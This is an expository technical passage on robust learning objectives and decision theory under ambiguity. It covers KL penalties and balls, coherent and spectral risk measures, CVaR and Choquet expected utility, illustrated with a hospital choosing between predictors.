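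$$\varphi(x + k) = a(k)\,\varphi(x) + b(k).$$

Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this equation. The linear ones give expected utility. Uncertainty aversion makes φ concave, so the only exponential left is $-e^{-x/\lambda}$, which is equivalent to a KL penalty by the closed form. No other penalty or φ gives preferences that belong to both classes.

### A more curved loss

The logarithm in the closed form does not affect which model has the lowest score, so the KL-penalized learner minimizes the average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ under q. Andrews and colleagues point out that a researcher who trusted the reference model completely and used the exponentiated loss would rank decision rules the same way.

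One hospital doubts the 10% figure for rare scans and uses a KL penalty with λ = 2. A second hospital trusts the figure but thinks harm grows like $e^{\ell/2}$. It considers the step from a loss of 2 to a loss of 6 about 16 times as bad as the step from 1 to 2, rather than four times as bad. Its average harm is 3.49 with F and 2.72 with G, so it chooses G, as the first hospital does. The two would also agree about every other set of predictors, as long as each predictor has a definite loss on each scan. Strzalecki calls such acts purely subjective and notes that choices among them cannot distinguish multiplier preferences from expected utility.

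This does not make the protection illusory. Because the score is a maximum over all distributions, every p satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ell] \le \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

At λ = 5 and a rare share of 0.3, this gives an upper bound of 2.56 on F's expected loss, which is actually 2.5. The bound holds for both hospitals, whatever their reasons for using the formula. But using a KL penalty is not in itself evidence that a learner is averse to ambiguity.

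### Where known odds make a difference

The two readings come apart when acts include lotteries with known odds. A multiplier agent first averages utility over the known odds and only then applies the exponential, to whatever still varies with the state. Take Ellsberg's two urns, with a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for losing, λ = 1, and a reference probability of one half for each color in the unknown urn. A bet on the known urn pays an average utility of 0.5 in every state, so it is worth 0.5. A bet on either color from the unknown urn is worth

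$$-\log\!\left(\tfrac12 e^{-1} + \tfrac12\right) = 0.38.$$

The agent prefers the known urn for both colors, even though it has a single reference distribution.

For a learner, the order of averaging matters only if the predictor randomizes. At λ = 2, the predictor H, which loses 2.6 on common scans and 0.6 on rare ones, scores 2.47, and F scores 2.50. Suppose a fair coin decides which of them reads each scan. A learner that averages over the coin before exponentiating gets losses of 1.8 on common scans and 3.3 on rare ones, and the mixture scores 2.01. A learner that exponentiates each realized loss and then averages over coins and scans together gives the mixture a score of 2.49, between those of H and F. Both learners could describe their objective as a KL-penalized worst case, but only the first gains from hedging. The second maximizes expected utility with a more curved loss.

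Whether the Ellsberg pattern appears also depends on what counts as a state. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describes Ellsberg's other urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A sensible person may prefer a bet on red to one on black, yet prefer a bet on black or yellow to one on red or yellow. These choices violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in also paying on yellow. A multiplier agent cannot make them if the state is the color of the ball. But if the state is the number of black balls, a bet on red wins with probability one third in every state, and a multiplier agent can prefer it to a bet on black. Ordinary KL-penalized training treats the data point as the state, so it corresponds to the first case.

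Strzalecki shows how to measure λ in people. The sure amount someone would accept instead of a bet on the known urn reveals the curvature of their utility. Given that curvature, the sure amount they would accept instead of a bet on the unknown urn reveals λ. Someone training a model has usually measured neither. If they picked the loss for convenience, they can't tell how much of the exponential's curvature corrects the loss and how much expresses distrust of the data.

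### Penalty and constraint

A KL penalty and a KL ball can lead to different choices even when they give an option the same worst case. At λ = 5, the worst-case share for F is 0.232, which is at a KL distance of 0.073 from the reference share of 0.1. A ball with that radius has the same worst case for F and scores F by its expected loss there, 1 + 5(0.232) = 2.16. The penalized score subtracts 5 × 0.073, or 0.37, for the distance of F's worst case from the reference, which leaves 1.79. G scores 2 under both objectives, so the hospital chooses G under the ball, although it chose F under the penalty.

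The general relation, with η for the radius, is

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\le\eta} \mathbb{E}_p[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda > 0}\left\{\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right] + \lambda\eta\right\}.$$

The extra term λη can change the ranking only because the minimizing λ differs between models. At a radius of 0.073, it is 5 for F and about 0.8 for H, and it approaches zero for G. With λ fixed at 5, the worst case is at a distance of 0.073 for F, 0.006 for H and zero for G. For any one choice between F and G that a ball leads to, some λ gives the same choice, but no single λ matches a given ball across all decisions. Bhole and colleagues describe risk-sensitive control as a soft version of the robust problem, with the multiplier fixed in advance.

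The penalty and the ball also respond differently to the size of the losses. If the hospital multiplies every loss by 2.5 and keeps λ at 5, F scores 6.25 and G scores 5, so the penalized choice switches to G. Under a ball, every score is also multiplied by 2.5, so the ranking stays the same. The switch violates certainty independence, because mixing each predictor's enlarged losses, at a weight of 0.4, with a constant act that loses nothing restores the original losses.

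The difference is just as large for models whose loss barely varies. QuantEcon's graphs of indifference curves have a kink at the riskless plans under a ball constraint and none under a penalty. In the example, the ball adds 0.66 to F's mean loss and the penalty adds 0.29. If the gap between F's two losses halves and the mean stays the same, the ball adds 0.33 and the penalty only 0.06. A ball therefore gives a learner more reason than a penalty does to remove the last small differences in loss between groups of data.

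Andrews and colleagues set out which axiom characterizes each criterion within the variational class, and they add a criterion that combines the two.

| Criterion | Cost of a distribution p | Characteristic axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint (DRO) | Zero in the set, infinite outside | Certainty independence |
| Multiplier | λ·KL(p‖q) | Sure-thing principle |
| Constrained multiplier | λ·KL(p‖q) in the set, infinite outside | A rule for combining a constraint ranking with a multiplier ranking |

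An agent who accepts both certainty independence and the sure-thing principle maximizes expected utility. The constrained version is useful when someone trusts some features of a model more than others. At λ = 2, the penalized worst case for F has a rare share of 0.575, far above 0.3, the most the hospital's staff consider possible. Keeping the penalty but restricting the share to their range lowers F's score from 2.50 to 2.19. G still wins, but the comparison no longer depends on a share that the staff consider impossible.

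A decision maker who adopts a different criterion may still make the same decision. For large-sample estimation under squared error, Andrews and colleagues found that maximum likelihood remains optimal when the researcher penalizes misspecification by KL divergence and either imposes no constraints or fixes only the means of certain sample averages. Constraints on higher moments do change the best estimator.

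### When every model may be wrong

A reference distribution with a penalty expresses distrust of one model, and a set expresses uncertainty about which of several models is right. A learner can have both concerns. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, combine them in a criterion built on a set Q of structured models, the ones that the agent has substantive reasons to consider. All other distributions are unstructured and serve only to test how badly the structured models might fail. With a KL penalty and losses in place of utilities, the criterion is

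$$\max_{p}\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[\ell] - \lambda \min_{q \in Q}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right\} = \max_{q \in Q}\; \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right].$$

Suppose the hospital has good reasons to consider rare shares from 0.05 to 0.15. Ordinary DRO over that range still chooses F, and so does a penalty with λ = 5 around the single share 0.1. With both the range and the penalty, F scores 2.15 and the hospital chooses G instead.

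The axioms involve two rankings. The first is the agent's considered judgment, which may leave some acts unranked. It places one act above another only if the act does at least as well under the penalized criterion for every structured model. The second ranking governs actual choices and must be complete and consistent with the first. When the considered judgment does not favor an uncertain act over a constant one, the agent chooses the constant act. In the example, F scores 1.41 if the structured share is 0.05 and 2.15 if it is 0.15, while G scores 2 in both cases. The considered judgment therefore leaves them unranked, and the agent chooses the constant act, G.

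Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take Q as given information, as a learner does. Ordinary DRO corresponds to an infinite λ, which makes the criterion the worst case over Q. This describes an agent who is averse to ambiguity among the models but unconcerned that all of them may be wrong. An agent whose preferences satisfy certainty independence must have this attitude. Since the cost is zero only for structured models, a learner who uses a hard KL ball is treating every distribution in the ball as a model with substantive support.

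The working-paper version, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), proves that for KL and similar penalties, an agent who fears misspecification still bets on event A over event B whenever every structured model makes A at least as likely. The criterion only partly separates the two concerns. The parameter λ adjusts the fear that all the models are wrong, but nothing adjusts the agent's attitude to ambiguity among them, because it always takes the worst structured model. The published version therefore adds a more general criterion that allows Bayesian probabilities over the models.

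*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) extends this work by using separate components for perceived ambiguity, the attitude to it and the fear of misspecification. Formenti applies the criterion to games in which players get only partial feedback about their opponents, and finds that a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium may no longer be an equilibrium. Even a player whose beliefs about the opponents are correct may distrust those beliefs enough to prefer a different action.

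## Why is every coherent risk measure a worst case over distributions?

Financial mathematicians reached the worst-case formula by a third route, which began with the capital that a bank must hold against its losses. A risk measure ρ assigns a number to a random loss X, which has a value in every state, as F = (1, 6) does. A regulator can read ρ(X) as the capital that would make the position acceptable. In the 1990s banks mostly used value at risk, the smallest amount that the loss stays within with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100, so each has a value at risk of zero. The chance that at least one defaults is 7.8%, so together they have a value at risk of 100. A bank could therefore avoid the capital requirement by putting the loans in separate subsidiaries.

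### Coherent and convex risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For every constant c and every λ > 0,

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{Monotonicity:} && \rho(X) \le \rho(Y) \ \text{ if } X \le Y \text{ in every state}\\
&\text{Cash additivity:} && \rho(X + c) = \rho(X) + c\\
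&\text{Scaling:} && \rho(\lambda X) = \lambda\,\rho(X)\\
&\text{Subadditivity:} && \rho(X + Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)
\end{aligned}$$

Value at risk satisfies all but the last.

Scaling is doubtful for large positions, because a bank that has to sell ten times as many shares in a hurry may lose more than ten times as much. In 2002 Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied dropped it and replaced subadditivity with convexity,

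$$\rho(\alpha X + (1-\alpha)Y) \le \alpha\,\rho(X) + (1-\alpha)\,\rho(Y).$$

Every coherent measure is convex. The entropic risk measure, which is the closed form of the KL penalty, is convex but not coherent.

### From the axioms to a set of distributions

With finitely many states, ρ is coherent if and only if there is a nonempty, closed and convex set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions such that

$$\rho(X) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[X].$$

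The maximum of expectations over a set of distributions is coherent because each expectation satisfies the axioms and the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima.

For the converse, call a loss X acceptable if ρ(X) ≤ 0, and let A be the set of acceptable losses. Scaling and subadditivity make A a convex cone, meaning that sums and positive multiples of acceptable losses are acceptable. A is also closed, because monotonicity and cash additivity imply that changing a loss by at most δ in every state changes ρ by at most δ. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of distributions under which no acceptable loss has a positive expectation.

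By cash additivity, X − ρ(X) has a score of zero and is therefore acceptable, so every p in $\mathcal{P}$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}_p[X] \le \rho(X)$. We still need a p whose expectation comes as close to ρ(X) as we like. Take any number m below ρ(X). Then X − m is not acceptable, so a hyperplane through the origin separates it from A. That is, there are weights $w_s$, one for each state, with

$$\sum_s w_s Y_s \le 0 \ \text{ for every } Y \in A, \qquad \sum_s w_s (X_s - m) > 0.$$

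A loss of −1 in one state and 0 in the others is acceptable, so no weight is negative. The weights are not all zero, so we can rescale them to sum to one. They then form a distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ under which the expected loss exceeds m. This holds for every m below ρ(X), so the highest expected loss over $\mathcal{P}$ is ρ(X).

When the hospital considers rare shares from 0.05 to 0.3, a random loss (a, b) is acceptable if 0.95a + 0.05b and 0.7a + 0.3b are both at most zero. These losses fill a wedge in the plane, with one edge for each end of the range. Subtracting 2.5 from F's losses gives (−1.5, 3.5), which lies on the edge for a rare share of 0.3.

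If ρ is only convex, A need not be a cone, and the same argument gives

$$\rho(X) = \max_p\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[X] - c(p)\right\}, \qquad c(p) = \sup_{Y \in A} \mathbb{E}_p[Y].$$

This is the variational criterion for losses. Under a coherent measure, any positive multiple of an acceptable loss is also acceptable, so the penalty c(p) can only be zero or infinite. The measure is therefore the worst-case expected loss over the set of distributions with zero penalty.

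With infinitely many states, the separating weights may be only finitely additive, meaning that the probability of a union of infinitely many disjoint events need not equal the sum of their probabilities. *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2000) extended the theory to this case. Adding a continuity condition called the Fatou property gives ordinary distributions. It requires ρ(X) to be at most the lower limit of the scores $\rho(X_n)$ whenever bounded losses $X_n$ converge to X. Even then, there may be no distribution that attains the worst case.

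### The same conditions on preferences

If utility is the loss with its sign reversed, each condition on ρ has a counterpart among the axioms for preferences.

| Risk measure | Preferences |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | An act at least as good in every state does not rank lower |
| Cash additivity and scaling | Certainty independence |
| Cash additivity alone | The weaker form, which allows swapping one constant act for another at a fixed weight |
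| Subadditivity, or convexity without scaling | Uncertainty aversion |

The reasons for accepting the paired conditions differ. A regulator wants subadditivity so that splitting up a portfolio never lowers the total capital requirement. Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted uncertainty aversion because hedging can reduce exposure to unknown odds. The risk axioms don't refer to odds, known or unknown. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021) point out in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* that a traditional risk measure needs no probability distribution unless law invariance is also required. The proof still produces a set of distributions, but that set need not represent anyone's uncertainty about the odds.

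### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR at level α is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases under a reference distribution q. Its set of distributions is

$$\mathcal{P}_\alpha = \left\{p : p(s) \le \frac{q(s)}{\alpha} \text{ for every state } s\right\}.$$

The highest expected loss over this set comes from putting as much probability as the cap allows on the state with the highest loss, then on the next highest, and so on until the total is one. Each state's cap is 1/α times its reference probability, so the total reaches one when the states used have a combined reference probability of α, counting only the used part of the last state. The worst distribution is therefore q restricted to the worst fraction α of cases and rescaled by 1/α, and its expected loss is CVaR.

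For computation, learners use a different form. For any p in the set and any number μ,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[X] = \mu + \mathbb{E}_p[X - \mu] \le \mu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\max(X - \mu, 0)\right],$$

and the lowest value of the right side over μ is exactly CVaR. A learner can thus minimize over μ and the model's parameters together, without searching for the worst distribution.

Suppose the hospital averages the worst quarter of cases, and the reference share of rare scans is 0.1. The cap on the rare share is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The cap on the common share exceeds one and has no effect, so the set is every p from 0 to 0.4. F's worst case is 1 + 5(0.4) = 3. Averaging directly gives the same value, because the worst quarter is the 10% of scans that are rare plus another 15% that are common, and (0.10 × 6 + 0.15 × 1)/0.25 = 3. G's worst case is 2, so the hospital chooses G. If it averaged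 the worst half instead, F and G would tie.

At α = 0.1, F's worst-case distribution contains only rare scans. CVaR training therefore gives no weight to examples the model already handles well. A KL penalty, by contrast, never removes a state from the worst case. Melo finds a similar contrast among worst-case priors in the model of costly attention.

### Dislike of bad outcomes or distrust of the distribution

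One hospital is certain of the 10% figure but judges a predictor by its average loss on the worst-served quarter of patients. Another cares only about the average loss over all patients but thinks the rare share could be anything up to 0.4. The first faces only risk and the second faces ambiguity, yet both give F a score of 3, and they would agree about every other predictor that has a definite loss on each scan.

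A hospital's choices under the KL penalty could also come from trusting its reference distribution and maximizing expected utility with a more curved loss. Choices under CVaR cannot be explained this way. In the earlier population, half of all scans are type C and a quarter each are types A and B. If neither predictor loses anything on C, one that loses 2.4 on both A and B has a CVaR of 2.4 at α = 1/4, compared with 4 for one that loses 0 on A and 4 on B. If both lose 4 on C, both have a CVaR of 4. Raising the loss on C equally for both predictors therefore turns a strict preference into indifference. This violates the sure-thing principle, so expected utility cannot reproduce these preferences, whatever curve is applied to the losses.

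Mixtures of the two attitudes can also give the same number. A hospital that averages the worst half of cases and thinks the rare share could be as high as 0.2 again gives F a score of 3. Bank regulators also combine these attitudes. *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (Wang and Ziegel, 2018) describes Basel rules under which a bank averages the worst 2.5% of losses and, for its stress adjustment, takes the highest such average over one-year windows of past data.

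Comparing F with an option whose odds are known would distinguish the two hospitals. Suppose a device loses 6 with a known probability of 10% and otherwise loses 1. The trusting hospital scores the device at 3, the same as F. The doubtful hospital scores it at 1.5 and strictly prefers it to F, as Ellsberg's subjects preferred the 50/50 urn. An agent may also have both attitudes. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, axiomatize such an agent, who uses several priors when the odds are unknown and distorts the probabilities when they are known.

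### Law invariance and probabilistic sophistication

A risk measure is law-invariant if it gives the same score to any two losses with the same distribution under q. Decision theorists call the corresponding agent probabilistically sophisticated. Such an agent assigns a probability to every event and cares about events only through those probabilities, but need not maximize expected utility.

The hospital's two-state example is too small to test this. Shapiro (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming*, notes that if no two groups of states have the same total probability, two losses have the same distribution only when they are identical, so every measure is law-invariant. Suppose that 80% of scans are common, 10% show disease A and 10% show disease B. Predictor J loses 6 on A, predictor K loses 6 on B, and each loses 1 on all other scans. Their losses have the same distribution,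 so every law-invariant measure gives them the same value. For example, both have a mean loss of 1.5 and a CVaR of 3 at α = 1/4.

But suppose A's share has been stable for decades, while B is new and its share could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3. If the ambiguity set fixes A's share at 0.1 and lets B's vary, J's worst case is 1.5 and K's is 2.5. Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, argue that requiring equal scores is unreasonable in such cases. They compare losses on ordinary property insurance, where data are plentiful, with losses on a stock that has a short history. They instead require law invariance only for losses that depend on well-understood events, and the set with A's share fixed meets this requirement.

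A sophisticated agent can't show Ellsberg's pattern but can show one that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer 1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. The odds are known, so ambiguity plays no part, but the choices violate independence.

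*Probabilistically Sophisticated Multiple Priors* (Grant and Kajii, 2005) constructs maxmin agents who choose this way. Such an agent takes a worst case over a set of distributions, yet has a definite probability for every event. It puts weight ε on the worst outcome and weight 1 − ε on the average that remains after discarding the best fraction γ of cases. If ε = 0.1, γ = 0.05, and 1 million has 0.7 times the utility of 5 million, the certain million scores 0.70 and the first gamble 0.64, while the 10% chance of 5 million scores 0.047 and the 11% chance of 1 million scores 0.040.

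Ziegel's *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) states a 2001 theorem of Shigeo Kusuoka for spaces without atoms, where one can split every event of positive probability into less probable ones. On such a space, every coherent law-invariant risk measure is the highest of a set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. Each of these averages is a spectral risk measure. Grant and Kajii found the same structure starting from maxmin preferences.

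### When sophistication forces expected utility

Suppose that all the distributions in a maxmin agent's set give some event the same probability, strictly between zero and one. Marinacci (2002) showed in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Multiple Priors* that if the agent is also probabilistically sophisticated, it maximizes expected utility.

The proof in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) shows why. A law-invariant set that contains p also contains every rearrangement of p among events that q makes equally likely. Since all members agree on the probability of E, each p must give the same probability to every event that is as likely as E under q. Suppose two disjoint events are equally likely under q but less likely than E, and adding the same third event to each makes both unions as likely as E. Each p gives the unions the same probability, so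 it also gives the two original events the same probability. If the states are divided into n equally likely pieces, then for large n every p gives each piece a probability of 1/n. Letting n grow shows that p = q, so the set has only one member.

Strzalecki also showed that the agreement condition holds exactly when the agent obeys independence for bets on some such event, and extended the result to variational preferences. For these preferences, distributions with equal penalty need only agree on the probability of some event, which can differ from one penalty level to another. Multiplier preferences with an atomless reference distribution avoid the collapse because they violate independence for bets on every such event.

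Marinacci regarded the condition as mild because a fair coin would meet it. Grant and Kajii reply that it excludes their whole family, including sets economists often use, which mix a reference distribution with a small weight on arbitrary others. This objection is persuasive if the set partly reflects taste, as it does for the hospital that trusts its 10% figure. If the set instead contains the distributions the agent considers possible, there seems to be little reason for those distributions to disagree about the odds of a fair coin.

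This disagreement also affects the label "ambiguity-averse". *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion* (Epstein, 1999) takes probabilistic sophistication as the neutral benchmark, so an agent who uses CVaR under a trusted distribution is neutral toward ambiguity. Paolo Ghirardato and Marinacci take expected utility as the benchmark, so any maxmin agent with more than one distribution, including this one, counts as averse. Defining ambiguity aversion as a preference for mixtures gives the same result as their definition here. Epstein's benchmark fits the ordinary meaning of "ambiguity-averse" better, since the hospital that trusts its distribution has no doubt about any probability.

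### Which ambiguity sets depend only on the loss distribution

Many DRO methods build the ambiguity set from a divergence of the form $\mathbb{E}_q[\phi(p/q)]$, where φ is convex and lower semicontinuous and φ(1) = 0. KL divergence is one example. For a ball of radius η > 0, Shapiro derives

$$\max_p \mathbb{E}_p[X] = \inf_{\lambda > 0,\;\mu}\left\{\mu + \lambda\eta + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\phi^*\!\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\lambda}\right)\right]\right\}, \qquad \phi^*(y) = \sup_{t \ge 0}\{yt - \phi(t)\}.$$

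The loss appears on the right side only inside an expectation under q, so the score depends only on the distribution of losses. CVaR is the case where φ is zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond it.

The result requires every p in the ball to give zero probability to whatever has zero probability under q. A ball defined by total variation, the sum of the absolute differences in probability, can break this requirement. If q is the empirical distribution, a p in that ball can put probability on data points outside the sample. The score then depends on the losses at those points, which the distribution of losses under q leaves out.

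When p stays within the sample, Shapiro's formula for a total-variation ball of radius η is η/2 times the highest loss plus (1 − η/2) times CVaR at level 1 − η/2. This is Grant and Kajii's criterion with ε and γ both equal to η/2. In the original two-state example, a radius of 0.4 allows rare shares up to 0.3, and the formula correctly gives F a score of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1.625 = 2.5. A learner who adopts this ball out of doubt about the data ranks models in exactly the same way as an agent who trusts the data and has a particular attitude to known risks. Every divergence ball that meets the condition can be read in both ways, so using one is not in itself evidence of ambiguity aversion in Epstein's sense.

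Wasserstein balls, by contrast, depend on the distances between data points. The Wasserstein distance from q to p is the smallest possible total, over all ways of moving probability to turn q into p, of the amount moved times the distance it moves. Shapiro shows that exchanging two points can change the ball even when all points are equally likely, unless they are all equally far apart.

Suppose that scans of disease A look much like common scans and lie at distance 1 from them, while scans of B lie at distance 4 from both. With a radius of 0.2, A's share can rise from 0.1 to 0.3, but B's only to 0.15. J scores 2.5 and K scores 1.75, although their losses have the same distribution under q. A trusting agent who cares only about that distribution would rank them equally. But the ranking doesn't match the hospital's doubts. The ball allows a larger rise in A's share, which has been stable for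 decades, than in B's, which is unknown, because the distances measure how similar the scans are, not how well anyone knows their frequencies.

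## How do spectral and distortion objectives correspond to Choquet expected utility?

When the share of rare scans can range from 0.05 to 0.3, the hospital values a one-unit bet on a rare scan at 0.05 and one on a common scan at 0.7. These values add up to 0.75 rather than 1, so they can't be probabilities. David Schmeidler's 1989 theory treats numbers like these as an agent's beliefs, without requiring that they come from a set of distributions. The matching objectives in machine learning sort the training losses and put more weight on the higher ones.

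### Capacities and the Choquet integral

A capacity v gives every event a number. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and an event never gets less than another event it contains. Additivity is not required. For a nonnegative X, the expectation taken with a capacity is the Choquet integral,

$$\int X\,dv = \int_0^\infty v(X > t)\,dt.$$

If X can be negative, we add a constant to make it nonnegative and subtract the constant from the result. When v is additive, the Choquet integral is the ordinary expectation.

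A loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so a learner needs the conjugate capacity $\bar v(A) = 1 - v(A^c)$, where $A^c$ is the event that A does not happen. For the hospital, $\bar v$ is 0.3 for a rare scan and 0.95 for a common one. F's loss is 1 on every scan plus 5 more on rare scans, so its Choquet integral is 1 + 5(0.3) = 2.5, which equals its worst-case expected loss.

Two acts are comonotonic if they never order a pair of states in opposite ways:

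$$[X(s) - X(s')]\,[Y(s) - Y(s')] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all states } s, s'.$$

F and H are not comonotonic, because F is worse on rare scans and H is worse on common ones. A constant act like G is comonotonic with every act. Schmeidler kept the other axioms of expected utility but required independence only when the three acts are pairwise comonotonic. He proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks acts by $\int u(f)\,dv$ for some capacity v, which its choices determine uniquely.

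The correspondence rests on a result that Schmeidler published in 1986. As *Aggregate then evaluate* states it, a score is a Choquet integral exactly when it is monotone, gives the constant 1 a score of 1, and is additive over comonotonic acts. This holds because we can build any act with finitely many values from layers, as with F's 1 and 5. The layers are comonotonic because they sit on nested events, so the act's score is the sum of their scores. Each layer's score is its height times the capacity of its event.

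### When a capacity gives a worst case

A capacity is convex, or supermodular, if

$$v(A) + v(B) \le v(A \cup B) + v(A \cap B).$$

Its core is the set of probability distributions P with P(A) ≥ v(A) for every event A. Schmeidler's agent is uncertainty-averse exactly when v is convex. It is then also a maxmin agent, with the core as its ambiguity set:

$$\int X\,d\bar v = \max_{P \in \text{core}(v)} \mathbb{E}_P[X].$$

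With finitely many states, we can show this by ordering the states from highest loss to lowest and constructing a distribution. The first state gets the probability $\bar v$ assigns to it, and each later state gets the amount by which $\bar v$ rises when that state joins the ones before it. Because v is convex, adding a state to an event raises $\bar v$ by no more than adding it to a smaller event inside that one, so the resulting distribution is in the core. It gives every event of the form "the loss exceeds t" the highest probability the core allows, so no other member of the core has a higher expected loss.

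Neither Choquet expected utility nor maxmin expected utility is a special case of the other. A Choquet agent whose capacity is not convex may like ambiguity, which a maxmin agent never does. With two states, every interval of shares of rare scans is the core of some convex capacity, but with three states some ambiguity sets are not the core of any convex capacity. Suppose rare scans show disease A or disease B, and the hospital knows its model will go to one of two clinics.

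| | Common | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North clinic | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| South clinic | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

A predictor that loses 1 on common scans, 3 on A and 6 on B has an expected loss of 2.1 at the north clinic and 2.0 at the south clinic, so its DRO score is 2.1. The highest probability of A or B is 0.4, at the north clinic, and the highest probability of B is 0.2, at the south clinic. The Choquet integral using these two probabilities is 1 + 2(0.4) + 3(0.2) = 2.4. This is the expected loss in a population with 20% A and 20% B, which is in the core but matches neither clinic nor any mixture of the two.

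### Distortions and sorted losses

The simplest way to make a capacity is to transform a reference distribution q. A distortion is an increasing function g with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, and it gives $\bar v(A) = g(q(A))$. For n equally likely training examples with losses $\ell_{[1]} \le \dots \le \ell_{[n]}$, the Choquet integral becomes a weighted sum of the sorted losses,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\ell_{[i]}, \qquad \sigma_i = g\!\left(\tfrac{n-i+1}{n}\right) - g\!\left(\tfrac{n-i}{n}\right).$$

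Let g be the square root and the reference share of rare scans be 0.1. Rare scans get a weight of √0.1 = 0.316, so F scores 1 + 5(0.316) = 2.58 and the hospital chooses G. The core requires p ≤ √0.1 and 1 − p ≤ √0.9, so the implied ambiguity set contains every p from 0.051 to 0.316.

Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that such a weighted sum is coherent exactly when the weights are nonnegative, sum to one and never decrease as outcomes get worse. He called these measures spectral. For a distortion, the condition on the weights means g is concave. To show that the weights must not decrease as outcomes get worse, Acerbi took two losses that rank a pair of states in opposite ways. Adding them shifts some of the total from the worse outcome to the better one. If the better outcome had the larger weight, the measured risk of the sum would exceed the two separate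 risks added together, violating subadditivity. Value at risk fails this way because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on worse outcomes.

G scores 2 under every distortion, but F's score depends on the shape of g.

| Objective | g(t) | F's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | t | 1.50 | F |
| Worse of two random scans | 1 − (1 − t)² | 1.95 | F |
| Worst of three random scans | 1 − (1 − t)³ | 2.36 | G |
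| Square root | √t | 2.58 | G |
| CVaR of the worst quarter | min(4t, 1) | 3.00 | G |

### Training on sorted losses

*SOREL* (Ge and Jiang, 2024) writes the sorted sum as a maximum over the permutahedron, the set of all rearrangements of the weights and all mixtures of those rearrangements. Sorted-loss training is therefore DRO with the permutahedron as its ambiguity set. With ten training scans, one of them rare, the square-root weights range from 0.051 for the lowest loss to 0.316 for the highest. The rare scan's weight can be anywhere in this range, the same interval as above.

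Training is difficult mainly because an example's weight depends on its rank among all n losses, which can't be determined from a small batch. Suppose the hospital draws two scans at random and applies the square-root weights for a pair, 0.71 and 0.29. F's score averaged over such pairs is 1.69, below its true 2.58, so a hospital that relied on these scores would choose F over G. Because g is concave, this average never exceeds the true score, and the gap shrinks as the batch grows. Also, when two examples have nearly equal losses, a tiny change to the model can swap their weights, and Ge and Jiang show that training may then oscillate instead of settling.

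One remedy is to smooth the objective by subtracting a penalty on the weights inside the maximum. Ge and Jiang object that such methods are generally not guaranteed to reach the minimum of the original objective. Smoothing also turns a maxmin criterion into a variational one, whose rankings can depend on the scale of the losses.

Ge and Jiang's own method, SOREL, keeps the original objective and alternates between moving the weights a limited distance toward the current worst case and improving the model with those weights fixed. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the minimum grows roughly as 1/√ε, which is close to the best possible rate. The guarantee requires a strongly convex regularizer, such as a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement in *A Semismooth Newton Augmented Lagrangian Method for Sparse Spectral Risk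 Optimization* so that they can use a penalty that sets many parameters to zero. Their method ran faster than the established one they compared it with. Both guarantees assume convex losses, so neither covers neural networks.

Researchers now use spectral objectives in reinforcement learning, as in *Beyond CVaR* (2025), and in training language models on human feedback, as in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026). Spectral objectives can also arise as a by-product of other methods. *OrderDP* (2026) presents a way to discard training data during learning, and the method's surrogate loss is a spectral risk. Someone who uses the method to reduce computation therefore adopts a Choquet criterion, even if they never considered ambiguity.

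### Mixtures of CVaR

Spectral measures are the mixtures of CVaRs that appear in Kusuoka's theorem. The square-root measure, for instance, is half the mean loss plus half an average of CVaRs:

$$\rho(X) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_q[X] + \tfrac12\int_0^1 \text{CVaR}_{u^2}(X)\,du.$$

By the theorem, a law-invariant coherent measure with the Fatou property has the following form for some set M of such mixtures:

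$$\rho(X) = \sup_{\mu \in M} \int_0^1 \text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\,d\mu(\alpha).$$

A single mixture is enough if and only if ρ is additive over comonotonic losses. This condition holds for a total-variation ball restricted to the sample, because its score is a fixed mixture of the highest loss and one CVaR. It fails for a KL ball, because the worst distribution for one loss is usually not the worst for another loss comonotonic with it.

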